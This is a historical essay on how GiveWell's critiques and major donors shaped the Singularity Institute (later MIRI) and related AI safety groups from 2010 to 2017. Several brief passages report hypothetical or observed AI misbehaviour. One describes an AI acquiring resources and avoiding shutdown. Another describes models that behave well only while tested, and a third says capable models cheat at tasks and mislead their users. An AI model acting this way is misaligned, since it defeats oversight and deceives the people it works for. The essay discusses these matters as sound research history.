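# How outside critics and funders shaped early AI safety organizations, 2010–2017

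## The organizations, their critics and their donors

AI safety is the field of research on reducing the dangers of artificial intelligence. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American charity that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, was one of the first organizations to work on the most extreme of those dangers, human extinction. For its first ten years it depended on a narrow circle of supporters. Between 2010 and 2017 outsiders began to examine it. A charity evaluator asked whether donations to it did any good, academics disputed that the danger was real or near, and journalists described the people involved to a wider public. Over the same years wealthy donors put far more money into the field, and new organizations appeared at Oxford, Cambridge and Berkeley. Critics and funders overlapped, and a grantmaker that grew out of the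 charity evaluator eventually funded research that its own staff publicly doubted.

### The Singularity Institute and its purpose

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then 20 years old, founded the Institute in July 2000 with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. They planned to build an AI. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, the Institute gave its main purpose on its tax forms from 2000 to 2006 as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly AI" was its term for a very powerful AI whose goals are in harmony with what humans want.

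The aim then moved towards preventing a disaster. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff's history of the field's donors and institutions, dates the change to 2005, when the staff concluded that an AI more capable than people could do enormous harm. The wording on the tax forms changed two years later. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* of August 2011 gave the mission as ensuring "that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society". The earlier and later aims overlapped. Yudkowsky had written at length about giving an AI the right goals as early as 2001, and in 2011 the staff still hoped to build a Friendly AI themselves. They told a visitor that February that they were laying the groundwork for such a project, which might one day cost several million dollars a year.

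### The argument for the danger

The Institute set out its reasoning around 2010 in a short paper by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. An AI able to do AI research could repeatedly improve its own design, so that its abilities might quickly pass human ones, an "intelligence explosion" that the statistician I. J. Good had described in 1965. Whatever its goal, such a system could usually achieve it more reliably if it had more energy and raw material and nobody could switch it off. People need the same resources to live, so a much more capable system whose goal made no provision for them would take what they depend on, even without malice. Writing a goal that does provide for them is hard because human values are complicated and people cannot fully state their own. Testing might not reveal a mistake in the goal, since a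 system with the wrong goal would have reason to behave well until it was too strong to stop.

Yudkowsky and colleagues gave no date for any of this and admitted that the speed of an intelligence explosion was hard to estimate. They proposed giving AI the right goals from the start. An AI that began with good goals, they argued, would try to keep them while it rewrote its own code, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people. They also considered a worldwide treaty restricting AI but thought it would be very difficult to enforce. MIRI (2024) now seeks something close to such a treaty, and holds that an extinction-level catastrophe is extremely likely unless governments jointly suspend the most advanced AI research.

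### What the Institute did around 2010

Very little of the Institute's work in these years was technical research on Friendly AI. Yudkowsky spent much of 2006 to 2009 writing the "Sequences", a long series of online essays on how to reason well. In February 2009 he used them to start LessWrong, a discussion site that drew over 100,000 visitors a month two years later. From 2006 the Institute also ran the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on the future of technology, which had about 1,000 attendees by 2011. A visiting fellows program brought in students and other young people for a few months at a time from 2009. Staff and fellows also wrote papers on subjects such as arms control and machine ethics, and presented several of them at conferences on computing and philosophy.

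Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, left the plainest record of what the staff worked on, in his notes of an interview with Jasen Murray and others at the Institute (Karnofsky, 2011). Yudkowsky was turning his essays into two books. Michael Vassar, the president, was planning a panel of experts to sort out the scientific literature on subjects such as diet. Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman were trying to get the group's ideas into academic journals, and Peter de Blanc had submitted a paper to a conference on general AI. The fellows were working on models of "friendliness", on decision theory, and on why humanity has seen no sign of alien life. The *Strategic Plan* of that August supports this account, stating that even if fundraising stayed level, Yudkowsky would finish the books "and return to Friendly AI research".

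All this cost roughly $500,000 a year. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000 and Salamon $36,000, and most of the fellows got only room and board. The Institute's gross receipts for 2009 were $631,794, according to a figure its chief operating officer, Amy Willey, sent to Karnofsky. A prospective donor who went through its tax filings for a LessWrong post, *SIAI* (2011), found that it had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009. He also found that it depended heavily on a few large donors, not the many small ones he had expected. In 2007, three men gave a total of $323,000.

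Later filings, which ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* collects, give the scale for the years that followed.

| Year | Revenue | Expenses |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $915,000 | $645,000 |
| 2011 | $946,000 | $956,000 |
| 2012 | $1,634,000 | $1,314,000 |
| 2013 | $1,722,000 | $702,000 |
| 2014 | $1,128,000 | $948,000 |
| 2015 | $1,659,000 | $1,653,000 |
| 2016 | $2,359,000 | $1,765,000 |
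| 2017 | $5,938,000 | $2,123,000 |

The Institute's spending fell by almost half in 2013, just after it sold the Summit and the "Singularity" name and turned to mathematical research. By 2016 its budget was about $2 million a year, which was small for a research institute but about three times what it had spent in 2010.

### The organizations that followed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford from its founding in 2005 until it closed in April 2024. The institute studied all kinds of existential risk, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to make the argument about AI respectable. As Campos and Schiff recount, it drew largely on ideas that members of the Oxford and Californian institutes had developed over the previous decade.

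Four more organizations opened within about three years, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge launched in July 2013. The physicist Max Tegmark and four others founded the Future of Life Institute in the spring of 2014. In January 2015 it held a conference in Puerto Rico that brought together academic AI researchers and people worried about the technology. OpenAI, a laboratory that set out to develop advanced AI safely, announced its existence in December 2015 and later released ChatGPT. The Center for Human-Compatible AI opened at the University of California, Berkeley, in August 2016 under Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook.

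In its 2011 plan, the Singularity Institute described itself as the only organization dedicated to mitigating catastrophic risks from AI. The claim was defensible then because the Oxford institute also worked on many other risks. Five years later, the Singularity Institute, by then renamed MIRI, had to justify its budget when well-connected university centers and a laboratory with far more money were also working on AI safety.

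### The critics

GiveWell was the critic that most influenced what came later. Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who had worked together at a hedge fund, started it in 2007 to find charities with strong evidence of results. Most of its recommendations concerned health and poverty in poor countries. GiveWell was small too, counting just over $1.5 million in donations to its top charities in 2010, less than twice the Singularity Institute's revenue that year. By 2012, according to GiveWell (2013), the money it influenced had grown to about $9.6 million.

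GiveWell took up the subject because its readers kept asking about it. In the June 2010 GiveWell blog post *Singularity Summit*, Karnofsky wrote that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed the matter off. He did not think the Institute was a strong opportunity for donors to do good, but said he was open to changing his mind. The interview eight months later did little to change his view. He told the staff that he accepted many of their controversial premises but doubted that they had the right team or approach. He published his full case against donating to the Institute in 2012.

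Academic critics mostly disputed the premises that Karnofsky had granted. Some thought human-level AI was too distant to plan for, and others thought the idea of a runaway superintelligence rested on confusion about what intelligence is. In September 2016, for instance, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni published a survey of AI researchers as evidence that experts did not regard superintelligence as a threat. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied. Academics were on both sides, and the number who were worried grew after 2014.

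Journalists were more interested in who believed the argument than in whether it was sound. The *San Francisco Chronicle* called the first Singularity Summit, in 2006, a coming-out party for transhumanism, a movement that hopes humans will remake themselves through technology. Such coverage brought the Institute attention but also tied its argument to a subculture that many scientists found odd.

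### The donors

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, was the largest early supporter. He gave $125,000 in 2007 and $250,000 of the $500,000 to $700,000 that the Institute raised in the year before Karnofsky's interview. He also became the first investor in DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory, after Yudkowsky introduced him to its founders. His giving to AI safety seems to have ended in 2015.

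The Institute's staff told Karnofsky that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had spent several days in the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to the Institute's ideas, and became a donor when he found none. Karnofsky interviewed Tallinn in May 2011. In the notes that GiveWell (2011) published, Tallinn compared the work to defusing a bomb. He conceded that it might prove irrelevant but said the stakes justified supporting it. Tallinn also helped to found the Future of Life Institute, and he has remained a major funder of the field.

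Elon Musk greatly increased funding for AI safety in 2015, when he gave $10 million for research grants awarded by the Future of Life Institute. That was about six times what MIRI spent that year. He was also one of OpenAI's first backers.

The fourth donor was Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It worked through Open Philanthropy, whose staff investigated and recommended grants, most of which Good Ventures paid for. Open Philanthropy began in 2011 as GiveWell Labs, a GiveWell project for causes with less evidence behind them, and now operates as Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy, and in 2016 he made the risks of advanced AI one of its priorities. That August it recommended $500,000 for MIRI "despite our strong reservations about MIRI's research". In March 2017 it recommended $30 million for OpenAI, about fourteen times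 MIRI's spending that year.

### A small world

Many of these people belonged to effective altruism, a movement named in 2011 by a group of Oxford academics. Its members use evidence and calculation to try to work out how a given amount of money or working time can do the most good. Some concluded that they should buy malaria nets, and others that preventing human extinction would matter more than anything else, even if the chance of success were low. Both conclusions were well established by July 2013, when Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, listed the movement's four main concerns as poverty, animal suffering, the long-term future and the growth of the movement itself.

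These connections meant that some outside critics were less independent than others. Nick Beckstead, who argued with Karnofsky in the comments under GiveWell's 2010 post and took the more favorable view of work on existential risk, led Open Philanthropy's investigation of MIRI six years later. Dario Amodei, who went on to co-found the AI company Anthropic, pressed Tallinn with doubts in the 2011 conversation and was one of four technical advisers to the 2016 investigation. By then, Muehlhauser had moved from MIRI to Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy acknowledged some of these ties. It preferred to review papers by MIRI's newer staff partly because another adviser, Paul Christiano, might have collaborated on older ones. The reviewers knew the work better than most strangers did, but some of the people they were judging were their friends and allies.

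### What they disagreed about

GiveWell and the Institute agreed from the start that AI could be extremely dangerous, but they disagreed about what donors should do about it. Some of the Institute's supporters thought even a tiny chance of preventing extinction was worth funding. Karnofsky would not be persuaded by a huge benefit when nobody could credibly estimate the chance of achieving it. He and the Institute also came to disagree about whether advanced AI would be a tool that computes and displays options for a person to use or an agent that chooses actions and carries them out. The Institute's argument that AI was dangerous depended heavily on the assumption that it would be an agent.

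After 2013 MIRI had mathematical results to show, and the dispute moved to whether those results were any good and whether they were relevant to the kind of AI that companies were building. Funders had to decide how much to give while experts disagreed on both points, and neither a disaster nor the absence of one could settle the matter in time. People also disagree about how much the organizations changed because of their critics and how much they would have changed anyway as they grew and the technology advanced. Much more evidence is available on all of these questions now than in 2017, and it favors different sides on different questions.

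## GiveWell's case against donating to the Singularity Institute

Karnofsky took two years to build his case against giving to the Singularity Institute. When he first wrote about it, in June 2010, he knew it only from two blogs and from talking to Vassar, its president, and he doubted that it was a good use of a donor's money. By May 2012 he had interviewed its staff and one of its main donors, had read most of Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning, and had come to think that giving it money might harm the cause it existed to serve.

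### First doubts

Karnofsky explained his position in August 2010, in the comments under his post on GiveWell's blog. He wrote that he valued future generations and that a project that cut the odds of a planet-wide catastrophe by 1% would deserve a lot of investment. But he had discussed many proposals and doubted that any of them would improve humanity's chances more than ordinary charity does, since ordinary charity also makes the world richer and more capable. He was also bothered that the arguments for funding such work would have sounded equally good whatever the facts were about the world, the proposal or the people involved. The case for the Institute seemed to depend on almost no such facts, whereas the case for a charity that hands out malaria nets depends on the nets reaching people.

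Holden Karnofsky preferred projects that would show some result within a few years, because results expose mistaken beliefs. Almost everything he later wrote about the Institute came back to this preference. He also said that most people who did not support existential risk charities seemed "overly dismissive" to him.

### A sympathizer's posts on LessWrong

That same August, a graduate student in mathematics brought the argument to LessWrong, a forum closely tied to the Institute. He signed his comments on GiveWell's blog as Jonah S. and had given all his donations to VillageReach, one of GiveWell's top-ranked charities. He wanted more people to work on existential risk and thought the Institute was putting them off.

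In *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), Jonah S. argued that an advocate whom people do not believe can do a cause more harm than silence would. He reasoned that people who hear a claim they find unbelievable, even a true one, think less of the speaker and the cause. Others keep away to avoid being linked with it. Fewer people then work on the risk, so the risk rises. His main example was Yudkowsky's account of what would happen if a meteorite hit him: Vassar would take over responsibility for "seeing the planet through to safety", and a colleague would watch for "another Eliezer Yudkowsky". Jonah S. concluded that donating to the Institute probably made extinction more likely. He advised donors to withhold their money and to tell the Institute that they would give it once the staff took more care over what they said.

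Jonah S. had only thin evidence, mostly the reactions of clever people he had met in graduate school. Carl Shulman, who worked with the Institute, thought it had increased interest in the subject overall, and Jonah S. accepted that reasonable people could differ on this. As Jonah S. understood it, Vassar had told him that anyone put off by such remarks was too irrational to be of much use. If Vassar did say this, he was dismissing scientists whose help the Institute would need.

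In *Other Existential Risks* (2010), Jonah S. argued that the Institute could not be confident that AI deserved priority over other dangers, because it had published no numerical comparison between work on AI and work on, say, nuclear war. He saw no good reason to accept Yudkowsky's view that superintelligence would arrive in one to ten decades, probably towards the early end. Yudkowsky's intelligence was not enough reason to accept it, he argued, since Alexander Grothendieck was one of the greatest mathematicians of the twentieth century and his ideas about saving humanity came to nothing.

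Shulman replied that the time left before 2100 was one and a half times as long as the whole history of AI. He added that computing power was growing predictably, which would let researchers run more experiments and reward methods that needed a lot of it. His reply has held up well, because today's AI methods depend on enormous amounts of computing power. It answered the doubt about timing, but the Institute still had no published comparison of the risks.

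The last post of the series, *Transparency and Accountability*, appeared on August 21. Jonah S. preferred to save money for some better organization in a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which the donor later recommends grants, because the Institute gave outsiders too little to judge it by. Yudkowsky's first response began, "I have difficulty taking this seriously." One monthly donor wrote that this comment had done more than anything else to persuade him to stop giving. A reader writing as Yvain made a better defense, pointing out that nobody could have measured the Manhattan Project in "cities destroyed per year" while it was under way, and that the Institute was likewise still doing basic research. Someone answering for the Institute said that it very much wanted GiveWell's approval, but that neither organization knew how to measure progress against extinction directly.

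Jonah S. soon regretted how he had criticized the Institute. In *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*, published that October, he listed eight mistakes, including posting while the staff were busy with the Singularity Summit and making personal criticisms of Yudkowsky. Long conversations with Shulman had shown him that he had misunderstood some of the Institute's activities. He also explained that he had assumed, as GiveWell did, that a charity probably achieves much less than it promises unless strong evidence shows otherwise. Many of his readers started from the opposite assumption and thought he was singling the Institute out. In 2014 he added notes to the posts saying that their criticisms no longer applied to MIRI.

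### The interview of February 2011

In the interview, Karnofsky asked the staff about their work and then about money. GiveWell tries to establish a charity's room for more funding, meaning how much extra money it could use well. The staff said that they had no immediate plans for more, which Karnofsky took to mean that they were not asking GiveWell to send them new donors. He still had to decide whether to tell existing donors that the Institute was, in stockbrokers' terms, a "hold", meaning that they should keep giving, or a "sell". The staff later suggested that they could use more money, but as of January 2012 they had shown no interest in telling him how they would use it.

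Most of the conversation was about the Institute's achievements. Karnofsky said he knew too little about AI to trust his own judgment of its ideas, so he looked for signs that other people could check. He saw no patents and no products that could make money, and the publications were in philosophy, which he thought might not be relevant. The mission did not strictly require any of these, but he argued that people with rare insight into intelligence should be able to do something difficult that others had tried and failed to do. Aiming for such an achievement would also hold them to a standard other than their own intuition.

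The staff called this a fair view for an outsider and said they were trying to publish in academic journals for this reason. They had little to show partly because they had changed direction so often. Yudkowsky had started work on a programming language, Flare, and dropped it when he decided it solved the wrong problem. The staff were more doubtful about patents and products, since anything that helped people build general AI could also bring unfriendly AI closer. Karnofsky thought the risk was worth taking and suggested harmless areas such as speech recognition and translation.

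The staff had the stronger argument. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's general-purpose language models, and first demonstrated it on translation. Nobody could have known in 2011 that work on translation would lead to such models, but to pass Karnofsky's test, a safety organization would have had to help advance the technology it feared.

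Karnofsky said that talking with Tallinn was probably the best way for him to learn more, and the two spoke that May. In GiveWell's published notes, Karnofsky asked whether "this team, at this time" could build tools to deal with the danger or should only raise awareness of it. Tallinn wanted the team to try to build the tools. The conversation clarified Karnofsky's objections but did not increase his confidence in the team.

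### The post of May 2012

Karnofsky (2012) published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* on LessWrong on May 11, 2012. He explained that GiveWell as a whole stood behind the decision not to recommend the Institute, but that the detailed arguments were his own. He had shown a draft to several people who later had a part in Open Philanthropy's support for MIRI, including Amodei, Beckstead and Cari Tuna, and to Muehlhauser, by then the Institute's executive director. Muehlhauser answered that the complaints were mostly either correct, especially about "past organizational competence", or mistaken for reasons the Institute had never clearly explained in writing. Karnofsky printed this reply at the top of the post and counted it in the Institute's favor.

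He first restated the Institute's argument for the danger. In his version, somebody may within 20 to 100 years build an artificial general intelligence, a computer far more intelligent than people in every way that matters. It will probably have a utility function, a rule that scores possible states of the world, and will act to get the highest score. So somebody has to work out a theory of how to write a Friendly utility function before anyone builds one.

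Karnofsky had long assumed that the gaps he saw in this argument came from his own ignorance. After many conversations with supporters, and with skeptics who knew the subject, he no longer thought so. He made three technical objections, one of which was that the Institute had ignored the possibility of building advanced AI as a tool that only displays its answers. He gave each of the other two a probability of more than 90%.

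### A Friendly AI would probably fail

Karnofsky asked his readers to imagine that the Institute had built an AI vastly more intelligent than people and had a formal argument that the AI's utility function was Friendly. In this scenario, a hundred of the world's most intelligent and best-qualified people have checked the argument and found no fault. Karnofsky thought that if the Institute then switched the AI on, there was an over 90% chance of a disaster as bad as one caused by an AI with no Friendly design.

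He gave several ways an AI with a proof of Friendliness could still be dangerous. The proof could contain an error that everybody missed. It could be valid but rest on a wrong definition of safety, as often happens in cryptography. Wei Dai, a programmer known for his work in that field, had pointed out that cryptographers still make such mistakes after decades of practice, and that a proof of Friendliness would be harder to get right. The definition could also match what the designers wanted, but what they wanted could turn out to be terrible. Or the goal could be sound but the AI's picture of the world wrong, in a way that showed only after it had changed a great deal. By the Institute's own reasoning, even a small error in any of these would probably be fatal.

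The list reflected a general belief that complex plans usually fail when the planners cannot test them and correct their mistakes. The Institute's plan allowed no trial run. Karnofsky called it "the world's largest bet on a highly complex theory". He admitted that the 90% figure was a judgment for which he had no tight argument.

Muehlhauser agreed that Friendly AI was very hard and added further ways for it to go wrong, such as an AI whose values shift as its understanding of the world changes. But he thought that an AI built without such work would almost certainly be unfriendly, so the work was worth doing even if disaster remained 90% likely with it. Karnofsky's objection therefore counted against the Institute only if there was a safer course that its work made less likely. Karnofsky believed that tools were that course, which is why Muehlhauser said that the first objection depended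 on the one about tools.

Nobody has run the experiment Karnofsky described, because no AI yet has the power it assumes and companies do not build AI from a utility function they have proved safe. They train a model on huge numbers of examples and on feedback about its behavior, test it, release it, and try to correct its faults in the next version. Developers have thus relied on testing, as Karnofsky recommended, and have found many faults that no theory predicted. But researchers have also found models that can tell when they are being tested and behave better because of it, which limits how much reassurance a successful test can give. The Institute had warned of something close to this around 2010. The Institute, now called MIRI, no longer defends the plan Karnofsky criticized. It is calling for a halt to the most advanced AI research, and seems at least as pessimistic as he was about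 the chances of getting AI right on the first attempt.

### Its theory would probably be irrelevant

Karnofsky's other 90% concerned the future that the Institute was preparing for. Computers already surpassed people at some tasks, and the number of such tasks was steadily growing. If that continued, general AI would not suddenly appear in a world otherwise like that of 2012. Friendliness theory seemed to him to need such a "discrete jump", and he had seen no public argument that one was likely.

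Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell argued that without a sudden jump to general AI, specialized programs would become very powerful first. These programs might help so much in preparing for general AI that earlier theory would become useless, or they might change the world so much that the theory no longer applied. He had told Jaan Tallinn that some of the Institute's work was like trying to design Facebook before anyone used the internet.

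Even if AI ability jumped suddenly, a separate theory of Friendliness might not be needed, because making an AI intelligent and making it Friendly might turn out to be the same job. The programmers of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, could judge its intelligence only by how well it helped people. If AI kept developing that way, good behavior would come with ability. Karnofsky thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would come to seem "essentially nonsensical, irrelevant and/or unimportant".

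The Institute answered that its case did not depend on a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Muehlhauser argued that machines would eventually do most of the world's work, and not necessarily as people wished. He said research could improve the odds of a good outcome, and might take so long that it should start at once. The Institute wanted to train experts who could tell how a given design would affect the things people value and which research was likely to stay relevant, rather than perfect one blueprint for an AI decades away. Yudkowsky argued similarly in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that very different kinds of AI would share many inner workings and require many of the same insights.

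Some parts of Karnofsky's prediction have held up much better than others. So far, he has been right that AI would not advance in one sudden jump. It has improved very quickly since 2012, but through a long series of versions that the public could use and researchers could study. He was wrong to expect that the most important programs would be a growing collection of specialized ones. The systems that changed ordinary work were general-purpose models that write, translate and program.

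Karnofsky's guess that good behavior would come with ability was half right. Training a model to follow instructions makes it more useful and usually better behaved. But very able models still cheat at tasks and mislead the people they work for. Every leading AI company employs researchers to work on this, which they call the alignment problem and which is recognizably what the Institute meant by Friendliness. So his claim that the distinction itself would stop mattering, to which he assigned a 90% probability, looks clearly wrong. He also predicted that the theory the Institute developed would most likely be irrelevant. That prediction was much more accurate, since the methods companies use today draw little on it.

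Holden Karnofsky mentioned the usual objections to the Institute but did not rely on them. One was that general AI might be far off or less powerful than the staff expected. Another was that an unfriendly AI might prefer to negotiate with people, just as humans might rather bargain with mosquitoes than try to wipe them out, if mosquitoes could negotiate. People had already discussed these points at length, and he wrote that he would have considered the Institute's case strong if they had been the only objections.

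### The organization

The second half of the post was about the Institute's staff. GiveWell could usually judge a charity by whether its program had worked before, but nobody had ever done what the Institute was attempting, so Karnofsky had to judge whether its staff seemed able to do it. He feared that this would look personal, and he praised their sincerity and their wish to be right even if that meant being impolite.

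Karnofsky's first complaint was that the Institute argued badly. Raising awareness of the danger was one of its main aims, and its staff and supporters had published an enormous amount, but he had never found a clear reply to any of his three objections. Muehlhauser accepted much of this, saying that the writing was often vague and that the Institute lacked the money and staff to answer every objection properly.

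Karnofsky also thought that if the Institute had argued well for something so important, it would have won more impressive endorsements. Supporters had mentioned Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but he could find no public statement in which either man agreed with the Institute's particular views, and he suspected that they disagreed. Thiel wanted faster innovation in general, and Kurzweil expected safety to come from openness and strong institutions. Both might have been supporting the Summit more than the Institute's ideas. The criticism was fair, and Muehlhauser replied only that the Institute had not tried very hard to get endorsements. But this part of Karnofsky's post left out the best counterexample, Tallinn, who openly supported the Institute's ideas and whom Karnofsky had interviewed himself.

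He repeated his 2011 complaint that the staff avoided tests of their ability. The strategic plan and new monthly reports were an improvement, but their goals were either trivial, such as a new website, or vague, such as publishing more papers. Muehlhauser agreed that tests were valuable but said that commercial products would distract from the mission, and that forecasts about events 30 years away could not give quick feedback. He was right about the forecasts, but that did not explain why the Institute had published so little for other researchers to criticize.

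The staff and their admirers also seemed to believe that they were more rational than other people. Karnofsky had enjoyed the Sequences and disagreed with very little in them. But he wrote that essays about rationality do not show that their author is rational, just as good essays about basketball do not show that their author can play. He would have been more impressed by major prizes, successful businesses or great wealth. He worried that overconfidence was already doing damage, because the staff could blame rejection on other people's poor reasoning instead of improving their arguments. It could also lead them to hire only people who already agreed with them. Muehlhauser answered that rationality predicts success only weakly, which is a reasonable objection to using wealth as the test. But he conceded that he and his colleagues had often overrated their own rationality.

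The Institute wanted to develop Friendly AI, but its staff were running a website, training people in rationality and writing popular books. Muehlhauser explained that a research team would need at least a few million dollars a year and willing mathematicians, and that the Institute had to build a movement before it could get either. Karnofsky had anticipated this defense. He argued that if the Institute's real work was teaching people to reason, it was even more important to show that its teachers reasoned well.

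The last item was the theft of $118,803 by two former employees. The Institute recorded the loss in its accounts for 2009, when its budget was $541,080, so the theft equaled about 22% of the year's budget. Karnofsky thought a loss this large in such a small organization meant a serious failure in hiring, financial controls or both, and he could find no satisfactory public account of it. The LessWrong donor who examined the tax filings for *SIAI* in 2011 had learned only that the Institute was taking legal action to recover the money. Later in 2012, Muehlhauser said that courts had ordered both people to repay everything they took, but that the Institute had so far recovered only several thousand dollars. He said it had merged its bank accounts and that at least three staff members now checked them regularly. He also admitted that before his time the Institute had ignored its accountant's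 recommendations, which largely confirms Karnofsky's judgment.

Many LessWrong readers had heard these complaints before. In *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*, a discussion thread on this half of the post, one commenter described them as "pretty persistently bubbling beneath the surface" of the site and doubted that the post had persuaded anyone. Another replied that the post had greatly persuaded him, because he had often heard on LessWrong that the Institute was a good place to donate.

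### Why donors should withhold money

Karnofsky said that people who cared about the Institute's mission would probably serve it better by not giving to the Institute. This went further than the usual advice from charity evaluators, which is that a donor's money would do more good elsewhere. He had two independent reasons.

One of Karnofsky's objections was that the Institute might increase the danger from AI if its theory encouraged people to build powerful agents when they could have built safer tools. He did not put much weight on this, since he thought it far more likely that the theory would have no effect at all.

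The other reason was about incentives. Some donors supported the Institute because nobody else was working on the problem they cared about most. An organization in that position can count on their money however it performs. Karnofsky suggested that these donors put the money in a donor-advised fund with "existential risk" in its name. The Institute would then have a reason to improve, and anyone thinking of starting a rival would see that money was available. Jonah S. had proposed something similar two years earlier. Karnofsky did not want to close the Institute down, and he thought the case for giving it some money was stronger than the case for giving it as much as it already had.

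Karnofsky's plan depended on a better organization appearing. Wei Dai asked him to describe one that would meet his standard, and to say how likely it was to exist within five or ten years if donors followed his advice. Well-regarded centers did open at Cambridge and Berkeley within about four years, so donors who saved their money in 2012 would have had somewhere to give it. But the new organizations also drew on ideas and supporters that the Institute had helped to gather, and it might have gathered fewer on a smaller budget. In any case, donors as a whole did not follow the advice, and the Institute's revenue rose by more than 70% in 2012.

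Karnofsky hoped the post would have one of three effects. Somebody might show him he was wrong, in which case he would probably try to raise money for the Institute himself. The Institute might accept the criticism and improve within a few years. Or it might refuse to change and lose support to other ways of doing good. He rejected the argument that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation, and noted that the Institute's leading figures rejected it too.

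Karnofsky specified what could change his mind. He wanted clear answers to his three technical objections, or a change in the Institute's position. A public endorsement of its particular arguments by Thiel or Kurzweil would move him a little, and more impressive achievements or supporters could also change his view. He promised to read up to 50,000 words of reply, provided that the executive director or a majority of the board had approved them for publication. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser had both published replies by September. Karnofsky did not recommend the Institute after reading them, and four years passed before Open Philanthropy, under his leadership, recommended its first grant to MIRI.

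## The Singularity Institute's case for its own support

Karnofsky had offered to read up to 50,000 words in the Singularity Institute's defense, and by Muehlhauser's count he got 13,940. These were Muehlhauser's *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012), a long comment on how the Institute had improved, and Yudkowsky's post on tool AI. Much of the rest of the defense is in conversations that the participants later published. Karnofsky talked and exchanged emails with Tallinn in 2011, and he met Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky in October 2013 and January 2014, after the Institute had become MIRI. The three defenders emphasized different points, and they conceded a good deal.

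### An important problem that few people worked on

Muehlhauser thought AI mattered more than other existential risks because a Friendly AI could help prevent all the others, whereas preventing an engineered plague would only give humanity some years before the next dangerous technology. He also thought an AI disaster was more likely to kill everyone, because a nuclear war or a pandemic would probably leave survivors in bunkers, but a hostile superintelligence could search for them. Yet in 2012 he could name only two organizations that worked directly on the problem, his own and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

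Yudkowsky did not expect this to change. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), the transcript of the October 2013 meeting, he said that civilization did not seem to be dealing with the problem, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford computer science graduate student, thought companies would have to solve part of it for their own reasons, because they would want AI to pursue goals too complicated to write down and would look for ways to make it learn them. Yudkowsky asked who was working on that. Steinhardt did not know of anyone working on the general problem, though he mentioned programs that inferred a driver's goals from how the person drove. Yudkowsky said he believed that nobody would be working on it in 30 years either.

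The Institute had described the neglect accurately, but Yudkowsky had badly misjudged how long it would last, and he was proved wrong within four years. By 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, who had been at the meeting, were training AI to work out a goal from people's judgments of its behavior. Companies later trained their chatbots in much the same way.

GiveWell objected in 2012 that the neglect of a problem did not show that a donation would help solve it. Karnofsky commented on Muehlhauser's post that the post explained how good it would be to solve the problem, but not how likely a donor was to help solve it. He also compared the Institute with every charity that asks for money, while Muehlhauser compared it only with others working on existential risk.

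By January 2014 the two sides were closer. Karnofsky (2014) guessed in *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* that existential risks were neglected and said, "There's not nearly enough funding there." When Yudkowsky asked how much money Karnofsky would need to control before he funded work on dangers such as AI and bioterrorism, Karnofsky answered, "Less than Good Ventures has." He still wanted to find out what else was neglected before deciding. Muehlhauser said that neglect was a major part of his reason for working on the problem, and Yudkowsky accepted that with enough money in the field, the next donation should go to something like malaria nets. They therefore agreed that enough funding would defeat the argument from neglect, but the field was far from that level in 2014.

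One of Muehlhauser's supporting claims is weaker now than when he made it. When a reader asked why governments could not simply ban dangerous AI research, he answered that nuclear weapons need rare materials that inspectors can track, while AI research needs only "a few computers". Today the most capable models need huge data centers full of specialized chips, and MIRI itself wants governments to agree on a halt.

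### Starting before anyone could test the work

Tallinn did not know the Institute's research well and made no great claims for it. He thought its main contribution was pointing out the problem, since the AI developers he had talked to were often unaware of it. He hoped the Institute would build tools such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if it started to behave abnormally.

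Karnofsky answered with his comparison to designing Facebook before the internet. In their published notes (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Tallinn granted the point but said he was not treating the matter as an ordinary engineering project. He put the chance that an AI disaster would kill us at 10% or more, and he felt like someone with a terminal disease who looks for a cure whether or not the time is right. For the same reason, he did not care whether the Institute produced anything it could sell along the way.

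Amodei, who was also on the call, doubted that anyone knew enough to talk about defusing a bomb. He said there might be no bomb, or the actions meant to defuse it might be the most likely to set it off. Karnofsky added that a bomb squad might be on its way, and that people who knew nothing about bombs would not help the squad by thinking up ideas.

Karnofsky and Tallinn continued by email for six weeks. Karnofsky argued, as he would again in 2012, that later tools would make the Institute's work useless. A specialized "philosopher AI", for example, might quickly redo everything the Institute had done. Tallinn replied that Karnofsky could not assume that such a tool would appear and that its owners would use it for this purpose. He saw at least a 10% chance of general AI within two decades, and thought it too risky to wait. Karnofsky did not find the estimate unreasonable, but he doubted that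 general AI would come before a great many powerful specialized programs.

Each man thought the other's view needed too many things to be true at once. Karnofsky said he would change his mind if somebody persuaded him on the details, or if he saw a broad consensus among people who should know more than he did. Tallinn said he would see little value in the Institute's work if the first general AI was almost certain to be a harmless adviser that nobody would use to build anything more dangerous. He gave that less than a 10% chance, and probably less than 1%.

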